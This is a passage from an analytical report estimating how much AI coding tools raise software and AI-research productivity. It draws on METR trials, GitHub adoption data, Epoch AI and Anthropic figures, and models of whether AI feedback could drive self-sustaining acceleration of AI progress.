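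The first trial gives a rough idea of the possible error. A 20% cut in time would have made the programmers 1.25 times as fast, but they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the people surveyed overestimated by the same factor, the survey's range of 1.4 to 2 times would fall to about 0.9 to 1.3 times. People may judge their gains better after a year of practice, though, and the tools have improved greatly.

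### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured what programmers produced instead of asking them how much they produced. They followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, before and after they adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active programmer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-adopters from the same week would have been less reliable, because many of the non-adopters might have been using AI privately.

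The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools. The first suggests code as a programmer types, the second works alongside the programmer, and the third completes tasks alone.

| Output | Amount after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
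| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step from writing code to releasing software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to steps that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. At a value this low, even a lot of extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

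They also examined four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common from mid-2025, though hardly at all in one of the four, and total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to find users.

This evidence is observational, and people may adopt a tool just when they are about to become busier. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and found no difference in trends before adoption. Counting releases also misses improvements in what each release contains. Still, measuring only lines of code would have suggested an enormous rise in productivity, while finished output grew by about 30%.

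AI research has a similar chain of steps. A researcher can have an agent write 20 versions of an experiment, but someone still has to choose which to run, find the compute and decide whether the results are real.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

Epoch AI analysed code that OpenAI's engineers wrote for Codex, the company's coding agent. It examined the changes that 41 core contributors made to Codex's public repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate.

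In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the contributors' working days produced changes worth at least 24 hours of unassisted work. The share a year earlier was 2.0%, but that was only two of 101 working days. In the second half of 2025, which has far more data, the share was about 1%, so the recent rise is steeper than the yearly comparison suggests. Three-quarters of working days in the latest quarter still produced changes worth less than 12 hours of unassisted work.

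Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but for the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. A constant error in the estimates wouldn't create a rising trend, but one could appear if AI made the code longer and the models overestimated the difficulty of longer code. Epoch AI instructed the models not to judge by length alone.

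Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this means for research. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the time on code, and AI speeds up nothing else. If both kinds of work matter equally and can partly replace each other, research output is proportional to the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work. Eight times as much code then gives

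uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa found that the uplift barely depends on how easily code can replace other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If replacement is hard, researchers spend less time coding as AI speeds it up, so to produce eight times as much code they must code more than eight times as fast. The time they save goes into other research. If replacement is easy, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code.

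Much lower elasticities lead to implausible results. At an elasticity of 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast as before, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 would require a speedup of about 270-fold in Kwa's equations. Their estimate describes successive stages of software production, so it may not apply to a researcher's mix of tasks. But Anthropic's staff may also write a lot of code that adds little to research, as the GitHub data suggest other programmers do. For those programmers, the square-root rule would predict a fourfold rise in output from a 17-fold rise in lines of code, but releases rose only 1.3-fold.

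In METR's first trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Kwa adjusts for the extra lines, and for AI giving less help with the most important code, which reduces the uplift to about 1.8 to 2.1. People at METR also generate code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing a project's dependencies. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, from coding agents alone. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the method and the conclusion.

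The fourfold figure comes from a Slack poll of about 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026. Anthropic published the result in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely an overestimate. If the staff misjudged their productivity as badly as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be 2.7-fold.

These measures mostly concern engineering, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic comparison of models' and human researchers' decisions about what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Recent models also generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they do badly at complex debugging. A research project needs both kinds of skill, so a gain in one may do little for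 the project as a whole.

OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute going to internal coding models, but this figure is harder to interpret. The share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.2% to 20%. The rise is good evidence that OpenAI found these models increasingly worth running, but without the share itself, it doesn't show how much they contributed.

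### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% rise in research input for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This threshold depends on how much the index rises when software improves. They estimate that 1% more training compute raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and they assume that 1% better software has the same effect. One extra point then requires software efficiency to rise by about 15%, or 1/6.5 in logarithmic terms.

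If r is 1, making software 15% more efficient takes 15% more research input. Each new point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive to provide the extra input the next point requires. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

Their estimate of roughly 9% for the recent past comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The two models are 16 points apart. Cunningham and colleagues assume that uplift was negligible at the start, because early studies had found no clear gain, and fourfold at the end, as in the staff poll. The average gain per point is then

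ln 4 / 16 = 1.39 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% when compounded, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

The 9% is probably too high to compare with the threshold, which applies to all research input. The poll asked only about people's productivity, and research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI research has weights of about 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. The table gives this report's own calculations, which apply the labour weight to several estimates of uplift and assume there was no uplift in February 2025.

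| Uplift after 16 points | Source of the uplift | Gain per point, people only | Gain per point, all research input | Times stronger it would need to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic staff poll | 8.7% | 4.8% | 3.2 |
| 2.8 | Kwa, from merged code | 6.5% | 3.6% | 4.3 |
| 2 | METR survey, highest median | 4.3% | 2.4% | 6.5 |
| 1.4 | METR survey, lowest median | 2.1% | 1.2% | 13 |

The calculation also combines measurements that don't quite match, since the fourfold figure appears in the system card for Mythos Preview but the 16 points run to Opus 4.8. The starting point is uncertain too. If uplift was already 1.3 in early 2025, as METR's respondents recalled, the fourfold figure implies only 7% per point.

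A more important objection is that 9% may be much too low for the latest points, because it is an average over a period in which AI tools changed enormously. According to Kwa, code per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. The square-root rule implies that researchers' productivity rose by 58% in logarithmic terms in those six months, more than half of the total rise. The index rose by roughly a point a month over the whole period. If it kept that pace in those six months, each point added nearly 10% to productivity, compared with an average of 6.5% on the same measure. That is still below 15%, and it would be closer to 5% after allowing for compute.

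The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain, because it depends directly on r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's newer estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The fourfold figure would then be above the threshold, unless it is adjusted for compute, which lowers it to 4.8%.

The assumption that software and compute affect the index equally may also be wrong. If some methods help only in larger training runs, better software will add less to the score when compute is fixed, and each point will have to contribute more. The index also averages many skills that may matter little for AI research. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On the index's software engineering version, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

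Spending provides another check on the 9%. The cost-share method calculates the gain per point by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by the 15 to 30% increase in copies that one point is equivalent to. A 9% gain would require a share of about 30% to 60%, but Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low. Either AI models have contributed less than the staff poll implies, or labs have been spending much less on them than they are worth.

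### Is faster progress visible?

Even a large gain for researchers may speed up research as a whole only modestly. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.8 makes overall research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic's April 2026 system card reported a fourfold gain in a staff poll but described the effect on the company's progress as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". The company found that AI helped mostly with engineering and less with research judgement. It hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

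Progress across the industry has sped up, but the timing doesn't fit AI feedback very well as the cause. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst points out that this was at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help, and doubts that AI made any researcher at an AI lab faster before models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-Codex.

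Popst suggests that labs were instead scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. Suppose a lab at first spends 1% as much on a new training method as on the rest of training, and this ratio rises tenfold a year. After two years, the lab spends the same amount on each. From then on, spending on the new method can't grow much faster than the lab's whole budget, and the extra progress fades. In the first years, the extra progress would look much the same on a graph as feedback from AI models.

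Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, also sees no sign of an intelligence explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives a shortfall of only 1.7-fold (9% against 15%), but most of the difference disappears if uplift is lower than the staff poll suggests and compute counts as part of research. With the highest median in METR's survey, the shortfall in the table is 6.5-fold. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

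A later METR report, written with access to Anthropic's internal data, gives the strongest evidence that feedback has begun to affect the overall pace. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, quotes its main findings. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

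The first finding is much firmer than the second. Ruling out faster growth in compute leaves several other possible causes, including a shift of compute towards more productive methods, as in Popst's explanation. METR also used Anthropic's own capability index, and much of the data behind the index isn't public. Still, AI feedback fits the timing of this speed-up far better than that of the industry's speed-up in 2024, because coding agents were in wide use by late 2025.

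Anthropic may also have revised its earlier assessment. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company has since acknowledged that its progress could be twice as fast as in 2024–2025. This is a secondhand account of a cautious statement. If the pace did double, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, which happens to match Kwa's figures. But the two statements may not refer to the same measure or period.

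Many forecasters brought their timelines forward after METR's report. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, from the newsletter thezvi, broadly agrees with the direction of these changes but questions why people reacted so strongly to the exact points on one graph. It warns that past observations are noisy and that small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different forecasts.

Noahpinion also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than before. In their model, new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Progress can therefore speed up while returns fall, as long as research input grows quickly enough, and AI models are now part of that input.

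### How recent data distort the estimates

AI help grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and this can badly distort an estimate of r that counts only people. In a hypothetical example, the true r is 1, the number of researchers grows by 50% a year in logarithmic terms, and uncounted AI help doubles each researcher's output over two years. The doubling adds 35% a year, so research input grows by 85% a year. With an r of 1, software efficiency eventually grows at the same rate. Dividing by headcount growth alone gives an estimate of 85/50, or about 1.7, and an analyst who relied on it would wrongly forecast strong acceleration.

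The table shows how the error depends on the amount of uncounted help, with the same growth in the number of people.

| Rise in output per person over two years, due to AI | Growth of research input | Headcount estimate is too high by | True r if the headcount estimate is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No error | 1.40 |
| 1.4 times | 67% | 1.3 times | 1.05 |
| 2 times | 85% | 1.7 times | 0.83 |
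| 2.8 times | 102% | 2.0 times | 0.69 |
| 4 times | 119% | 2.4 times | 0.59 |

The same doubling over ten years of data would make the headcount estimate only about 1.14 times too high. Faster hiring also makes the error smaller. If staff numbers grow by 86% a year, as in Tadepalli's data on AI companies, a doubling over two years makes the estimate 1.4 times too high.

METR's survey respondents recalled uplift rising from 1.3x to 2x between March 2025 and March 2026, an increase of 43% in logarithmic terms. A seventh of that increase would be enough to bring Tadepalli's central estimate of r below 1.

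These corrections assume that software progress has fully caught up with the faster growth of research input, but catching up takes time. Suppose the researchers in the example don't duplicate each other's work, and software efficiency was growing by 50% a year before they had help from AI. Under the law of motion, efficiency then grows by an average of 64% a year over the next two years, well below its eventual growth rate of 85% a year.

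The true value is 1 throughout. An analyst who counts only people would calculate 64/50, or about 1.3, which is still too high. But one who counts the AI help correctly would calculate 64/85, or about 0.76, and might conclude that ideas were running out. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the returns when growth isn't steady as an unsolved problem. Delays between a discovery and the release of a model that uses it would lower both estimates further.

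Labs could reduce these errors by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI models for research, and the quantity of each. OpenAI must already track at least part of this, since it reported a 100-fold rise in the share of compute going to its coding models. Quarterly figures would also show when AI help began to grow quickly, and let analysts fit the full law of motion to the data without assuming steady growth.
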